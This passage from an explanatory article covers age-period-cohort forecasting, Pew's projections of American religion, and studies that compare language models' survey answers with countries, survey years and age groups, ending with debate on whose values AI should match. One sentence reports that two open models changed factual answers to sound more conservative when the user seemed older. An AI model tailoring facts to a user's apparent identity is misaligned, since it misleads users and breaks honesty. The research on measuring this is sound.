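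Kuang, Nielsen and Nielsen, in *Forecasting with the age-period-cohort model and the extended chain-ladder model*, worked out which forecasting methods avoid this problem. Demographers use such models for death rates and insurers use them for claims, but the mathematics is the same for opinions. In the divorce example, the period effects in the three surveys are 0, 2 and 4 points on the first account, 0, 6 and 12 on the second, and 0 throughout on the third. These series differ only by a straight line, which the age and cohort effects offset. If a forecasting method continues straight lines, the differences still cancel out in future years, and all three accounts give the same forecast. If the forecaster instead keeps the period effect at its latest value or its past average, the differences no longer cancel out, and the forecast depends on which account is used.

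Assuming "no further change" means something different on each account, so it is not as cautious as it may look. Kuang and colleagues prove that a forecast is the same on every account only if it continues the latest change in the period effect and adjusts the result by an amount that depends only on the bends in the series.

Several methods meet this condition, but they can give different forecasts. In the version of the table where a television series raised agreement by 5 points in 2010 alone, the averages are 32, 43 and 44 per cent. A straight line fitted to all three surveys gives about 58 per cent in 2040. Starting from 2020 and adding the average change per decade gives 56, while repeating the latest change of 1 point per decade gives 46. Each forecast is the same on all three accounts, so the identification problem doesn't affect them, but the forecaster still has to decide whether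 the old trend holds. Kuang and colleagues cite work in econometrics that favours fitted lines as long as nothing fundamental changes, and methods based on recent changes if something does.

A percentage cannot rise in a straight line for ever, because it cannot exceed 100. On the present trend, the share of 30-year-olds in the invented country who accept divorce would reach 100 per cent in 2100 and 106 per cent in 2110.

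### The generations of American religion

Religion in the United States is a useful real case because researchers have published projections that can be checked against later surveys. In 1972, 90 per cent of American adults told the General Social Survey that they were Christian, and 5 per cent had no religion. By 2021, the figures in Pew Research Center's own surveys were 63 and 29 per cent, according to its report *Modeling the Future of Religion in America* (2022).

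Another Pew study, *Religion Holds Steady in America* (Smith 2025), combined the 2022 and 2024 waves of the General Social Survey to compare people born in different decades.

| Born | Identify with a religion | Pray daily | Attend services at least monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 or earlier | 87 | 60 | 47 |
| 1950s | 85 | 59 | 44 |
| 1960s | 80 | 55 | 37 |
| 1970s | 73 | 51 | 33 |
| 1980s | 67 | 44 | 31 |
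| 1990s | 60 | 35 | 27 |
| 2000–06 | 59 | 24 | 26 |

If people keep their religion for life, these gaps alone will make the country less religious as the older groups die. In a 2016 article summarised by Fannon and Nielsen, David Voas and Mark Chaves argued for reading such gaps as cohort effects. In Britain, the share of each cohort with a religious affiliation stayed roughly level over the years and was lower than in the cohort before. Either only cohort effects were at work, or age and period effects cancelled out exactly. Voas and Chaves thought exact cancellation implausible and chose the first explanation. Their choice rests on an assumption that doesn't come from the data, but it is easy to accept.

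The British argument depends on each cohort's religiosity staying about the same as it ages, so it is harder to apply to the United States. Among Americans born in the 1960s who grew up Christian, 91 per cent were still Christian at 30, but only 83 per cent were by the time of Pew Research Center's 2022 projections. Such losses after 30 had been rare before the 1990s. Pew suggested that they might be a period effect, or that Christianity had passed a tipping point. As more people said they had no religion, those who rarely prayed or went to church may have found it easier to say so too. The British argument therefore doesn't settle what would happen in the United States if social conditions stopped changing.

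### Pew's projections to 2070

Pew's researchers simulated population change instead of extending a past trend. They started from the 2020 population by age, sex and religion, then simulated births, deaths, migration and *switching*, which means leaving the religion (or lack of one) in which a person grew up. Most switching happens between the ages of 15 and 29. At recent rates, 31 per cent of people who grow up Christian have no religion by 30, while 21 per cent of those who grow up without a religion become Christian. In some older cohorts, another 7 per cent of those who grew up Christian leave after 30.

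The four main scenarios differ only in what they assume about switching. The table gives the results as percentages of Americans of all ages.

| Switching | Christian, 2025 | Christian, 2050 | Christian, 2070 | No religion, 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops in 2020 | 63 | 57 | 54 | 34 |
| Continues at recent rates | 62 | 51 | 46 | 41 |
| Increases up to a limit | 61 | 47 | 39 | 48 |
| Increases without limit | 61 | 46 | 35 | 52 |

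In the third scenario, the share of people raised Christian who remain so does not fall below about half. Pew's researchers based this limit on a comparison with 79 other countries, where the lowest share was Britain's 49 per cent. Without the limit, 35 per cent of the population would be Christian by 2070. The researchers described the results as projections of what could happen under stated assumptions, not predictions, but thought the third scenario came closest to recent patterns.

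If Americans kept switching religion at constant rates, the decline of Christianity would slow over time. In 2019, 23 per cent of adults who had grown up Christian had no religion, and 27 per cent of those who had grown up without one were Christian. Although the second rate is higher, Christianity had lost about 50 million people and gained about 8 million, because about 215 million adults had grown up Christian and only about 30 million without a religion. As the two groups become more equal in size, similar rates produce smaller net losses. Even without a limit on switching, about a quarter of Americans would still be Christian in 2100.

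None of the scenarios includes a religious revival. Pew's researchers had no recent pattern of growth on which to base one, though they said that wars, economic crises or social movements might cause one. Voas expects no large revival and thinks that large-scale loss of religion is permanent, although shifts in other values have reversed in some countries.

### Births, deaths, migrants and people not yet surveyed

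The scenario without switching isolates the effect of age structure. The average American Christian was 43 in 2020, and the average person with no religion was 33. If nobody switched again, the Christian share would still fall by 10 points in fifty years, mainly through cohort replacement, as more Christians would die and more people without a religion would have children.

Pew's researchers tested other influences by changing one at a time in the scenario with constant switching:

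- **Fertility.** They expected women with no religion to have 1.6 children on average and Christian women 1.9. With equal fertility, the Christian share in 2070 is still 46 per cent.
- **Upbringing.** Among teenagers with Christian mothers, 83 per cent were Christian themselves. If every child took on the mother's religion or lack of one, 39 per cent of Americans would have no religion in 2070, instead of 41.
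- **Migration.** About 55 per cent of new immigrants were Christian and 32 per cent belonged to other religions. With no migration after 2020, the other religions would reach only 8 per cent of the population instead of about 12.

For lack of data, the scenarios use the same death rate for people of the same age, whatever their religion. They therefore cannot show what would happen if one group lived longer, a problem Abramson and Inglehart also had with their oldest postmaterialists.

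Any long projection also includes people no survey has reached. Two of the five age groups in the divorce forecast for 2040 were born in 2000 and 2010, but the last survey included no one born after 1990. Every American under 50 in 2070 will have been born after 2020, when Pew's projection starts. Pew's scenarios differ almost entirely because of what they assume about how these people, and those who were children in 2020, will behave in their teens and twenties.

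### What the later surveys found

Pew had already published US projections in 2015, assuming that religious switching would continue at a steady rate. But Americans left Christianity at an increasing rate throughout the 2010s, so by 2020 Christians made up about two thirds of the population, roughly the share Pew had projected for 2050.

The 2022 scenarios allowed for this acceleration, but by then the decline had paused. According to Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off*, 62 per cent of adults were Christian in 2023–24, and the share had been fairly stable since 2019. In Pew's yearly surveys from 2020 to 2025, about 70 per cent of adults identified with a religion, with no clear rise or fall. PRRI, another American research organisation, interviewed 40,000 adults in 2025 and also rejected claims of a religious revival.

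These surveys cannot yet show which scenario is closest to the truth. The four scenarios project shares of 61 to 63 per cent for 2025, and the measured share is 62, or about 63 without the people who gave no answer, whom Pew left out of its 2020 baseline. The highest and lowest scenarios are only 3 points apart in 2030, but 11 points apart in 2050. A flat average is also compatible with a long decline, since even in the scenario without switching the share falls only 1 point in the first five years.

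The expectation that people would keep leaving religion as before has so far proved wrong. One of the two reasons Smith and the other researchers gave for the pause, as Deseret News (2025) reported, is that from about 2019 religious Americans of all ages kept their religion at higher rates than expected. Among the oldest adults, 84 per cent identified with a religion in 2020 and 83 per cent in 2025. Among those born between 1995 and 2002, the figures were 57 and 55 per cent.

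People kept ageing after 2020 just as before. If age, period and cohort effects add together and the effect of ageing did not change, the period effect must have become less unfavourable to religion than it was in the 2010s. Survey data can identify such a change in trend only after it has happened, so a forecaster in 2019 who extended the earlier trend would have missed it.

A change in survey method makes the bend somewhat harder to measure. Pew interviewed people by telephone until 2019, then moved to online and postal questionnaires, which people may answer differently. When the General Social Survey moved mostly online for 2021, the share with no religion rose from 23 to 29 per cent in a single wave, perhaps partly because of the switch. The surveys since 2020 are easier to compare with one another than with earlier ones, so the recent stability is more certain than the exact size of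 the drop before it.

The second reason for the pause was that adults born from 2000 to 2006 were about as religious as those born in the 1990s, although the researchers had expected them to be notably less religious. In the General Social Survey, the two groups are also similar in religious identity and attendance, but daily prayer is 11 points lower in the younger group. Cohorts may therefore have stopped differing on some measures but not others.

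Even the similarity in attendance may not last. Smith found that the youngest adults had also looked as religious as slightly older ones in the past. In 2007, 52 per cent of the youngest adults attended services at least monthly, compared with 49 per cent of the next group. By 2014 attendance had fallen in both groups, but more in the younger one, which was now significantly behind. The new youngest group in 2014 started 5 points ahead of the next older group and was 3 points behind it by 2023–24. Smith suggests that many people aged 18 to 24 follow their family's customs because they still live at home, as 56 per cent did in 2022, and change their habits after they leave.

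If the youngest adults are religious partly because they still follow their parents' habits, that is an age effect. A forecaster who mistook it for a cohort effect would conclude too early that religious decline had ended. Someone who took people aged 18 to 22 to represent the young cohort an AI should match would make the same mistake, and might treat the parents' habits as the country's future values. Comparing people of the same age in different years avoids this. Among those aged 18 to 24, the share who identified with a religion fell from 74 per cent in 2007 to 63 per cent in 2014 and 56 per cent in 2023–24.

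The choice of starting year matters as well, as it did for postmaterialism. In the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe what they did the day before, the share of adults who had attended services on the previous Sunday rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 17 per cent in 2024. Both figures were below the 21 per cent recorded in 2019, before the pandemic.

The Pew Charitable Trusts points out that 80 per cent of the oldest adults are Christian, compared with 46 per cent of the youngest. The overall share can stay level only if young adults become more religious as they age or more religious generations follow them. No recent cohort has become more religious with age. A slower decline therefore seems more likely than lasting stability, though its pace depends on whether the conditions that stopped people leaving after 2019 continue.

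### Language models as forecasters

A forecaster could also ask a language model to predict a country's average survey results in 2030, giving it either the results up to 2020 or only a description of the country.

A fair test of this ability would use surveys from after the model's training text ends. The model may have picked up earlier results from news reports and academic papers, so a correct answer for 2018 could be remembered rather than predicted. The test also needs a simple method for comparison, such as extending the past trend in a straight line. If the model correctly predicts that 50 per cent of people in the invented country will accept divorce in 2030, but the line gives the same figure, the model has done no better than the line. It would show more skill by predicting a pause or reversal that then happened, provided that it did not also predict many that never happened.

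American religion would be a hard test of this kind. A model trained on text up to 2018 would have learned from two decades of reports about decline, with little to suggest that the decline would pause. A model trained on text up to 2025 could describe the pause without having predicted it.

The number of survey waves matters more in such a test than the number of questions. A model might correctly predict the answers to 200 questions in one later survey, but a single event, such as a recession, can shift many of those answers at once, so the correct predictions may reflect little more than one good guess about that year. Researchers would need several later waves, including some in which trends changed direction, to show that a model forecasts a society's values better than extending past trends in a straight line.

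## Which generation and which year do current AI models match?

A language model has no birth year, but researchers can ask it survey questions, measure how far its answers are from those of human respondents, and look for the country, survey wave or age group whose answers are closest.

### How researchers compare a model with a survey

Survey questions often have more than two answers, so researchers compare whole distributions of answers. Suppose the pollsters in the divorce example offered four answers: divorce is always, usually, rarely or never acceptable. A researcher could make a model answer many times and count the results, or read the probability it assigns to each option as the next word. The second method usually gives nearly all the probability to one or two answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto found in 2025 that models come closer to human distributions when researchers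 ask them to state a percentage for each option.

Researchers often measure the distance between two distributions by how many people would have to change their answer, and by how many steps. Suppose 10, 20, 40 and 30 per cent of people chose the four answers, and the model's output is 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent. To match the model, 10 per cent of people would have to move two steps, from the fourth answer, "never", to the second, "usually", which averages 0.2 steps per person. Researchers divide this by 3, the largest possible distance, and subtract the result from 1. The model scores 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

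In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) calculated this score for eight models, using 144 questions that the World Values Survey asked in 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 0.86, but the average of all the countries' answers was closer to most countries' answers than the models were. Three of the eight models, including DeepSeek-V3, did not beat this all-country average for any country.

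The results also depend on whether a researcher asks a model for its own answer, tells it to answer as a member of some group, or asks it to estimate how the group would answer. A chatbot may correctly estimate that 44 per cent of a country accepts divorce and still tell every user that divorce is fine. Only its own answers show which values it expresses, but these are hard to measure. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models lean towards socially desirable answers in questionnaires, and the format of the questions distorts the results.

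Some researchers compare simulated people with real ones individually, which can reward a model for ignoring minorities. If 44 per cent of adults accept divorce, a model that answers "no" for everybody is right about 56 per cent of them, while one that answers "yes" for a random 44 per cent is right about only 51 per cent, although its overall result is exactly correct. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found this kind of flattening when they trained six small models on World Values Survey answers. Agreement with real respondents rose in all six, but simulated people from different countries now gave nearly the same answers. On a measure of differences between countries, real respondents scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and less than 11 after it.

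### Forty countries over two decades

Most tests compare a model with a single survey wave, so they cannot show whether the model is out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) uses waves 4 to 7 of the World Values Survey (about 1999 to 2023) and covers the 40 countries that took part in wave 7 and in at least two of the earlier waves.

The answers to ten questions determine a position on a map that Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel developed. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and covers religion, obedience, national pride and abortion. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and covers happiness, trust, homosexuality, signing petitions and the four-goal question about postmaterialism. Each answer is scored by how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average of all respondents.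 For example, when respondents rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a ten-point scale, the average was 3.58 and the standard deviation 3.21, so a country that averages 5.19 scores 0.5. The position on each axis is the average of the scores for its questions.

Daryani and her co-authors asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate the distribution of answers to each question among "a population of adults", among adults living in a named country, or among adults living there in a named year. They asked every question ten times and averaged the results. This measures how the models represent a country, which may differ from how they answer a user from that country.

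When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey. When it named the country, the distance shrank to between 0.15 and 0.24. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The models matched Iran best and Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan worst. Daryani and her co-authors doubt that a shortage of text explains this, because most of these countries have languages that are well represented online.

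To find out which year a model's picture of a country came from, they prompted the model without naming a year and looked for the survey closest to its answer. They left out four countries that had hardly changed, so the table covers the other 36, except in the first column, which covers all 40.

| Model | Distance to latest survey | Countries where the latest survey was closest | Average lag behind the latest survey |
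|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 20 of 36 | 4.5 years |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 13 of 36 | 7.0 years |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 15 of 36 | 6.0 years |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 21 of 36 | 4.7 years |

The lags are less precise than they look, because a lag cannot be negative. If a model places a country beyond its latest survey, which may be where the country is today, the lag counts as zero. If the model misses in any other direction, an older survey may happen to be closest, which increases the lag. Picking one of each country's surveys at random would give the latest survey in about 11 of the 36 countries and an average lag of 1.2 surveys. Claude's average lag of 0.97 surveys and GPT's of 0.89 are not much better than random picking. Gemini and Qwen did clearly better, at about 0.7.

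The latest surveys date from 2017 to 2023, so even a model that matched them perfectly could be behind people's current values.

### Change, timing and reversals

Naming the year of the latest survey made almost no difference. It brought the answers closer to that survey by 0.009 units at most, and Claude's answers moved slightly further away. This is a weak test by itself, since "adults living in Argentina" and "adults living in Argentina in 2017" describe nearly the same people. The answers for earlier years are clearer evidence that the models handle dates poorly.

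Between a country's first and last surveys, the models' answers shifted in roughly the right direction in 83 to 92 per cent of the 36 cases, but usually not far enough. Among the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, Claude reproduced 45 per cent of the real shift in the median country, Gemini 56, GPT 58 and Qwen 68. Every model overstated the change in the four countries whose values had hardly moved.

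Nearly all the countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could easily get the direction right by applying this trend everywhere, without information about any particular country. Daryani and her co-authors therefore checked whether the models placed the changes in the right years. They compared each step in a model's answers with the real change over the same period, then shuffled the periods, so that a step from 2005 to 2012 might be compared with the real change from 2012 to 2017. If a model's answers reflect when a country changed, shuffling should make the match worse. It did so for Gemini and, barely, for Claude, but not reliably for GPT or Qwen. In the 14 countries with four surveys, where the test is more powerful, GPT also passed.

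The hardest cases are countries whose values reversed. To find them, Daryani and her co-authors calculated how straight each country's path was. A country that moves 0.30 units one way and 0.20 back travels 0.50 but ends 0.10 from its starting point, so its straightness is 0.10 divided by 0.50, or 0.2. They counted a path as a reversal only if its straightness stayed below 0.5 when they resampled the respondents, and as directional only if it stayed above 0.7. They counted countries that moved less than 0.13 units per decade as stable.

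| Path | Countries |
|---|---|
| Reversal (6) | India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea, Zimbabwe |
| Directional (10) | Brazil, Canada, Germany, Kyrgyzstan, Netherlands, Romania, Serbia, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
| Stable (4) | Colombia, Cyprus, Philippines, Russia |
| Ambiguous (20) | Argentina, Australia, Chile, China, Egypt, Hong Kong, Iran, Iraq, Malaysia, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, Singapore, Ukraine, United States, Uruguay, Vietnam |

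Vietnam also looked like a reversal at first, but its path was almost straight on a second set of value measures, so it was moved to the ambiguous group. The boundary of the stable group is somewhat arbitrary. With a limit of 0.16 instead of 0.13, at least twelve countries would count as stable, including Japan and Brazil.

Testing four models on six reversals gives 24 cases. In seven of them, the model's path turned sharply at the right survey, but only four of those also covered at least half the real distance: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned at the right time but moved only 19 per cent as far as the country did. The numbers are small, but Qwen reproduced no reversals, and no model reproduced more than two.

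### Why the latest wave can fit best on average

Liu, Kaneko and Chu had already measured how well five models matched each of waves 5, 6 and 7, using 75 questions that appeared in all three and prompts that named no country or year. The models matched the latest wave best. The researchers suggest this is because the people whose feedback shapes the models live in the present and the internet holds more text from recent years.

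Their choice of countries favours this result. For each model, they kept only the five to eight countries whose wave 7 results it matched about as well as the average of all countries did. The models fell short of that average in most places, so the countries kept were largely ones where a model had done unusually well on wave 7, and an earlier wave would have had to fit even better to be the closer match. For GPT-5, the countries and regions were Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the world.

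Even without this problem, a model can be closest to the latest wave on average and still lag in most countries. Suppose a model's answers are at a distance of 0.05 from the latest survey in one country and 0.30 from the one before. In two other countries, they are 0.20 from the latest and 0.15 from the one before. The average distance is 0.15 for the latest surveys and 0.20 for the earlier ones, although the earlier survey fits better in two of the three countries. Daryani and her co-authors found this pattern in real data. Claude's average distance was 0.180 for the latest survey and 0.184 for the one before, but an earlier survey was closest in 23 of the 36 countries.

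### Which age group the models resemble

*The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) compared six models, including GPT-3.5, with six age groups in wave 7 of the World Values Survey. It sorted the questions into thirteen categories, such as religion, security and trust in organisations, and put each question to the models in eight differently worded prompts. It then ranked the age groups by how close they were to the models. In the United States and China, the models were closer to younger adults in most categories, though not in happiness and well-being. The pattern was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria.

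Ranking age groups by how closely they match a model doesn't show how close the best match is. In the divorce example, 52 per cent of the 30-year-olds and 36 per cent of the 70-year-olds accepted divorce in 2020. A model that puts acceptance at 90 per cent is closest to the 30-year-olds, but it is still 38 percentage points above them. Liu, Maturi and their co-authors found model answers that were far from those of every age group, and they suspect that training on human preferences pushes models towards extremes.

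They also tried telling ChatGPT how old it was supposed to be. In eight of the thirteen categories, this brought its answers no closer to those of Americans of that age.

All six of these models are now old, and later studies mostly test instead whether a model can imitate people of a given age, with mixed results. *Value Portrait* (2025) gave GPT-4o the roles of people of different ages and compared its answers with those of 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. In the survey, conformity, tradition and security matter more to each older age group, but GPT-4o's answers showed no consistent pattern.

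*SocioBench* (2025) reports how often models correctly guess individual respondents' answers. On questions about citizenship, GPT-4o was right 44 per cent of the time for people aged 18 to 25 and 46 per cent for those over 65. On the environment, it was right 38 per cent of the time for both groups. These differences are small compared with the 8 or 9 points of variation reported within each group. There is no evidence here that models imitate the young better, but a model could imitate both groups equally badly and still sound like a young person when it isn't told whom to imitate.

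Other tests suggest that models exaggerate the differences between generations. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had models assign a political affiliation to people from different groups. Llama 3.1 70B labelled every Baby Boomer conservative and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled 90 per cent of them conservative, although the models chose "liberal" too often for most other groups. GPT-4o-mini labelled 82 per cent of Baby Boomers liberal.

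The newest test, *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026), compares three recent models with a European survey from late 2022. In that survey, people aged 18 to 34 in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden were lonelier than those over 64, by 0.9 to 1.3 points on a scale from 3 to 9. When asked to answer as people of each age, Mistral Small 4 portrayed older people as lonelier than the young in three countries, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in two. Both erred mostly by overstating older people's loneliness, in line with the common stereotype.

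DeepSeek V4 Flash got the direction of the age gap right in every country. In France, the size of its gap was almost exactly right, but only because it underestimated both age groups' loneliness by about 0.7 points. Mistral and GPT-5.6 Terra came closer to the real gap in every country when asked to estimate the distribution for each age group. Loneliness is an experience, not a value, so models may do better or worse on moral questions. But the test shows that a model can get a country's average right and still get the difference between its generations backwards.

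Which generation a chatbot matches may also depend on how old the user seems. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that two open models gave more politically conservative answers to factual questions when the user seemed older. A test that asks a chatbot survey questions without any sign of the user's age would miss this.

### How a model can be ahead and behind at once

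The findings seem to contradict each other. Three of the four models that Daryani and her co-authors tested placed countries too high on the self-expression axis, by 0.04 units for Claude, 0.09 for GPT and 0.12 for Qwen. Most countries have been moving towards self-expression, and younger Europeans score higher than older ones on postmaterialism, which is part of that axis. A model that places countries too high should therefore resemble younger people or a later survey, but the same models often resembled an earlier one.

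The map has two axes, and the closest survey depends on both. Suppose a country's surveys and a model's placement of it look like this:

| | Secular-rational | Self-expression | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 2005 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Survey of 2018 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Model | 0.05 | 0.20 | |

The model scores higher on self-expression than the country ever has. But the country became much more secular after 2005, and the model doesn't reflect most of that change, so it is closer to the 2005 survey. On average, Claude erred in the same way, placing countries slightly too high on self-expression and slightly too close to the traditional end of the other axis. It also had the longest lag.

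Qwen placed countries too far along both axes, in the direction most of them have been moving. It had the largest errors of the four models but nearly the shortest lag, because placing a country ahead of the latest survey counts as zero lag. A short lag therefore doesn't show that a model is accurate.

The averages also cover 40 countries with different histories, so a model may be ahead of one country and behind another. If a country has moved away from self-expression values, a model that places it too high on them will resemble the country's past on that axis too.

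The finding that models lean towards young adults comes from another kind of test. Liu, Maturi and their co-authors asked older models for their own answers, while Daryani and her co-authors asked newer models to describe a country. The same model could answer a question about religion much as a young American would and also describe Japan as it was in 2010.

### What a test of age, period and cohort would need

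None of these tests separates age, period and cohort. Daryani and her co-authors named years but no ages. Liu, Maturi and their co-authors named ages but had only one survey wave, which can't separate the effect of being young from that of being born recently. For example, everyone aged 18 to 24 in a 2017 survey was born in the 1990s. The 2024 result could mean that models resemble whoever is young, in which case a new model in 2030 will match people who are 18 to 24 then. It could also mean that models have picked up the views of one generation, in which case the 2030 model will match people in their thirties.

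A model's answer to one question can also match several groups. In the divorce example, a model that answers 40 per cent matches both the 30-year-olds of 2000 and the 60-year-olds of 2020. To tell such groups apart, researchers would need many questions whose answers have changed in different ways. For example, American confidence in the press changed mostly within cohorts, while views on sex before marriage changed mostly between them.

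The human data would have to cover several waves, record each respondent's age, and include enough people in every cell of the table. A World Values Survey sample of 1,200 people, split into six equal age groups, leaves 200 in each, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A longer data set can still have too few people from some generations. *Shifting Social Dispositions, Stable Prosocial Traits* (2026) uses personality tests that 773,714 people took between 1993 and 2023, but 349,217 of them were Millennials and only 199 were born before 1925.

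Researchers would then have to ask the model about every combination of age and year, keeping the wording and any clues about the user the same. An error about one kind of change can cause a worse error about another. Suppose a model gets all the age groups of 2020 right but, like the models in the 40-country study, reproduces only about half of the change over time. Its answers would show acceptance of divorce rising by 3 points per decade at each age, when it really rose by 6. For people born in 1970, its figures would be 46 per cent in 2000, 45 in 2010 and 44 in 2020, while the real figures were 40, 42 and 44. The model's figures would therefore show this generation becoming less accepting as it aged, when it actually became more accepting.

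Such a comparison uses only changes along the rows and diagonals of the table, so it needs no assumption about the separate effects. Testing whether a language model attributes too much of the change to ageing, for example, would need one. Researchers would have to make the same assumption for the model's table and the human one, since different assumptions could produce different estimates even from identical tables. The analysis of the personality tests uses the multilevel model that Bell and Jones criticised, which could assign a steady trend in a language model's answers to the wrong effect, as it can with human answers.

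## Should an AI match everyone's current values or give more weight to the young?

Tests can show which people a model resembles, but not which people it should resemble. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on models that serve people who disagree, separates the choice of whose judgments a model should match from the choice of what it should do when those people disagree. The second choice determines how much it matters whether the developer matches the model to all adults or only to the young.

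### What matching an average can mean

In the divorce example, 44 per cent of adults in 2020 found divorce acceptable and 56 per cent did not. A model could try to match them by giving everybody the same answer. That would be the majority's "no" for a yes-or-no question and the average for a rating, but the average may be an answer that hardly anyone gives. If half of a country rates divorce at 1 out of 10 and the other half at 9, a model that answers 5 matches the average even though nobody chose 5.

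*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways a model can reflect disagreement instead of averaging it out. Under *distributional pluralism*, a model gives its answers in the same proportions as the population, so 44 of every 100 users would hear that divorce is acceptable. Under *Overton pluralism*, named after the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable (the Overton window), every user gets all the reasonable answers. Under *steerable pluralism*, the model takes on a particular perspective, such as one country's. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation, in which a chatbot adopts its user's values, as steering. A fully personalised chatbot would need a society's average only for users it knows nothing about.

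Suppose a developer replaces the average of 44 per cent with the 30-year-olds' figure of 52. A model that always gives the majority's answer switches from "no" to "yes" for every user. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its support gives "yes" to 8 more users in every 100. A model that presents the range of views still includes both answers, but it might leave out a rarer view, such as that the state should ban divorce, if hardly anyone under 35 holds it.

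Proportional answers are the easiest to check, because surveys supply the percentages. But each user hears only one side, with no sign that the country is split, and two neighbours who ask the same question may get opposite answers. Training a model on survey answers can also push it towards a single answer. After such training, the six small models that Zhang and colleagues tested chose the most common human answer more often than people did, and they tended to choose a middle option when the options were ordered.

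A model that presents the range of views at least shows users that people disagree. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model trained to do this, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to combine their answers. But a range of views has no percentage to match, so someone still has to decide which views are reasonable and how much space each one gets. Proportional answers change whenever the weights given to different groups change, so they show most clearly the effect of each choice of target.

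### Counting every adult equally

Liu, Kaneko and Chu took the average of all countries' answers as the ideal goal, though only as a hypothesis, for the practical reason that no model can match every country at once. Within one country, there are also moral reasons to count everyone's values equally. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, summarises the philosopher Thomas Christiano's argument for equal votes. Christiano argues that people in a modern society share a common world, in which they depend on the same institutions and their interests are so entangled that everyone has roughly the same stake in how the society is run, and that equal stakes justify an equal say. If a chatbot that millions of people consult about marriage and children is part of this common world, a 70-year-old's view should count as much as a 30-year-old's.

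Giving people's views unequal weight in an AI's target is a smaller wrong than giving their votes unequal weight. Survey respondents were answering a researcher, not choosing what a chatbot should say, and nobody loses the right to vote or to argue because a chatbot's answers differ from their views. Still, equal weighting makes a target easier to defend to people who dislike the result, because their views counted as much as anyone else's.

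The average is also easier to measure. In a survey of 1,200 adults, the margin of error is about 3 points for the average but about 6 for the youngest of five equal age groups, which is nearly as large as the 8-point gap between that group and the average. Weighting all five groups unequally reduces precision much less than using only the youngest group, because every respondent is still included in the estimate.

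### Old surveys and ageing populations

An average of people's current values goes out of date, but a developer can update it with a newer survey. Giving the young more weight could also bring the target closer to future values, but only if values keep shifting toward theirs. The pause in America's religious decline after 2019 shows that this shift may not continue.

The average also depends on the number of people of each age. In the ageing version of the invented country, where the five groups make up 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent of adults from youngest to oldest, the target for 2020 is 42 per cent instead of 44, although nobody has changed their mind. Two countries could have the same values at each age and still have different targets because one had more births fifty years ago.

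Demographers often remove such differences by calculating what the average would be if the age groups had a standard size. With five equal groups, the target would be 44 again. But in the ageing country, this gives each 30-year-old three times the weight of each 70-year-old. Anyone who counts people equally has to accept the 42, because the country does have more old people and they do hold those values.

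Proposals for elections involve the same choice. The Intergenerational Foundation, a British campaign group, describes a scheme by the philosopher Dean Machin in which each vote counts for less as more people in the voter's age group turn out. The group says this gives each generation's interests "equal, or at least proportional" weight. In the ageing country, weighting generations equally gives 44 per cent, while weighting them by size gives 42.

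In *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice* (1998), the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs reports that the median Belgian elector was about 41 years old in 1980 and 45 in the late 1990s, and that demographers expected the figure to reach 56 by 2050. He feared that electorates with so many people near or past retirement would run up costs for younger people to pay, so he looked for ways to reduce the electoral weight of the old.

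### Why people with more years ahead might count for more

In a well-known proposal from 1970, Douglas Stewart, a visiting professor in California who was impatient with conservative retirees, argued that everyone should lose the vote at retirement or at 70, whichever came first. Van Parijs considered gentler rules, including one that gives each adult an extra vote for every 25 years that he or she can still expect to live. Under this rule, people in the United States in the 1990s would have had three votes at 18, two from about 27 and one from about 55.

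To apply the same rules to the divorce table, suppose its five age groups have 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 years left to live (these figures are invented). The target is the weighted average of the groups' views in 2020.

| Rule | Weight at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 | Target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every adult equally | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 44 |
| Nobody aged 70 or over | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 46 |
| One extra vote per 25 years left | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 46.2 |
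| In proportion to years left | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 46.7 |
| Youngest group only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 52 |

The three rules in the middle treat a 70-year-old very differently but produce nearly the same target, because the age groups' values don't differ much. Weighting by years left doesn't solve the problem of age structure either. In the ageing country it gives 44.8 per cent.

Van Parijs judges voting rules by their results. He assumes people vote partly in their own interest and wants rules under which such voters still leave the next generation no worse off. Angell defends extra weight for the young without relying on results. Many democratic theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and Angell argues that their say should be proportional to how much they are affected. If friends are ordering a takeaway and one of them is sick of Italian food after growing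 up on it, that person's vote should count for more.

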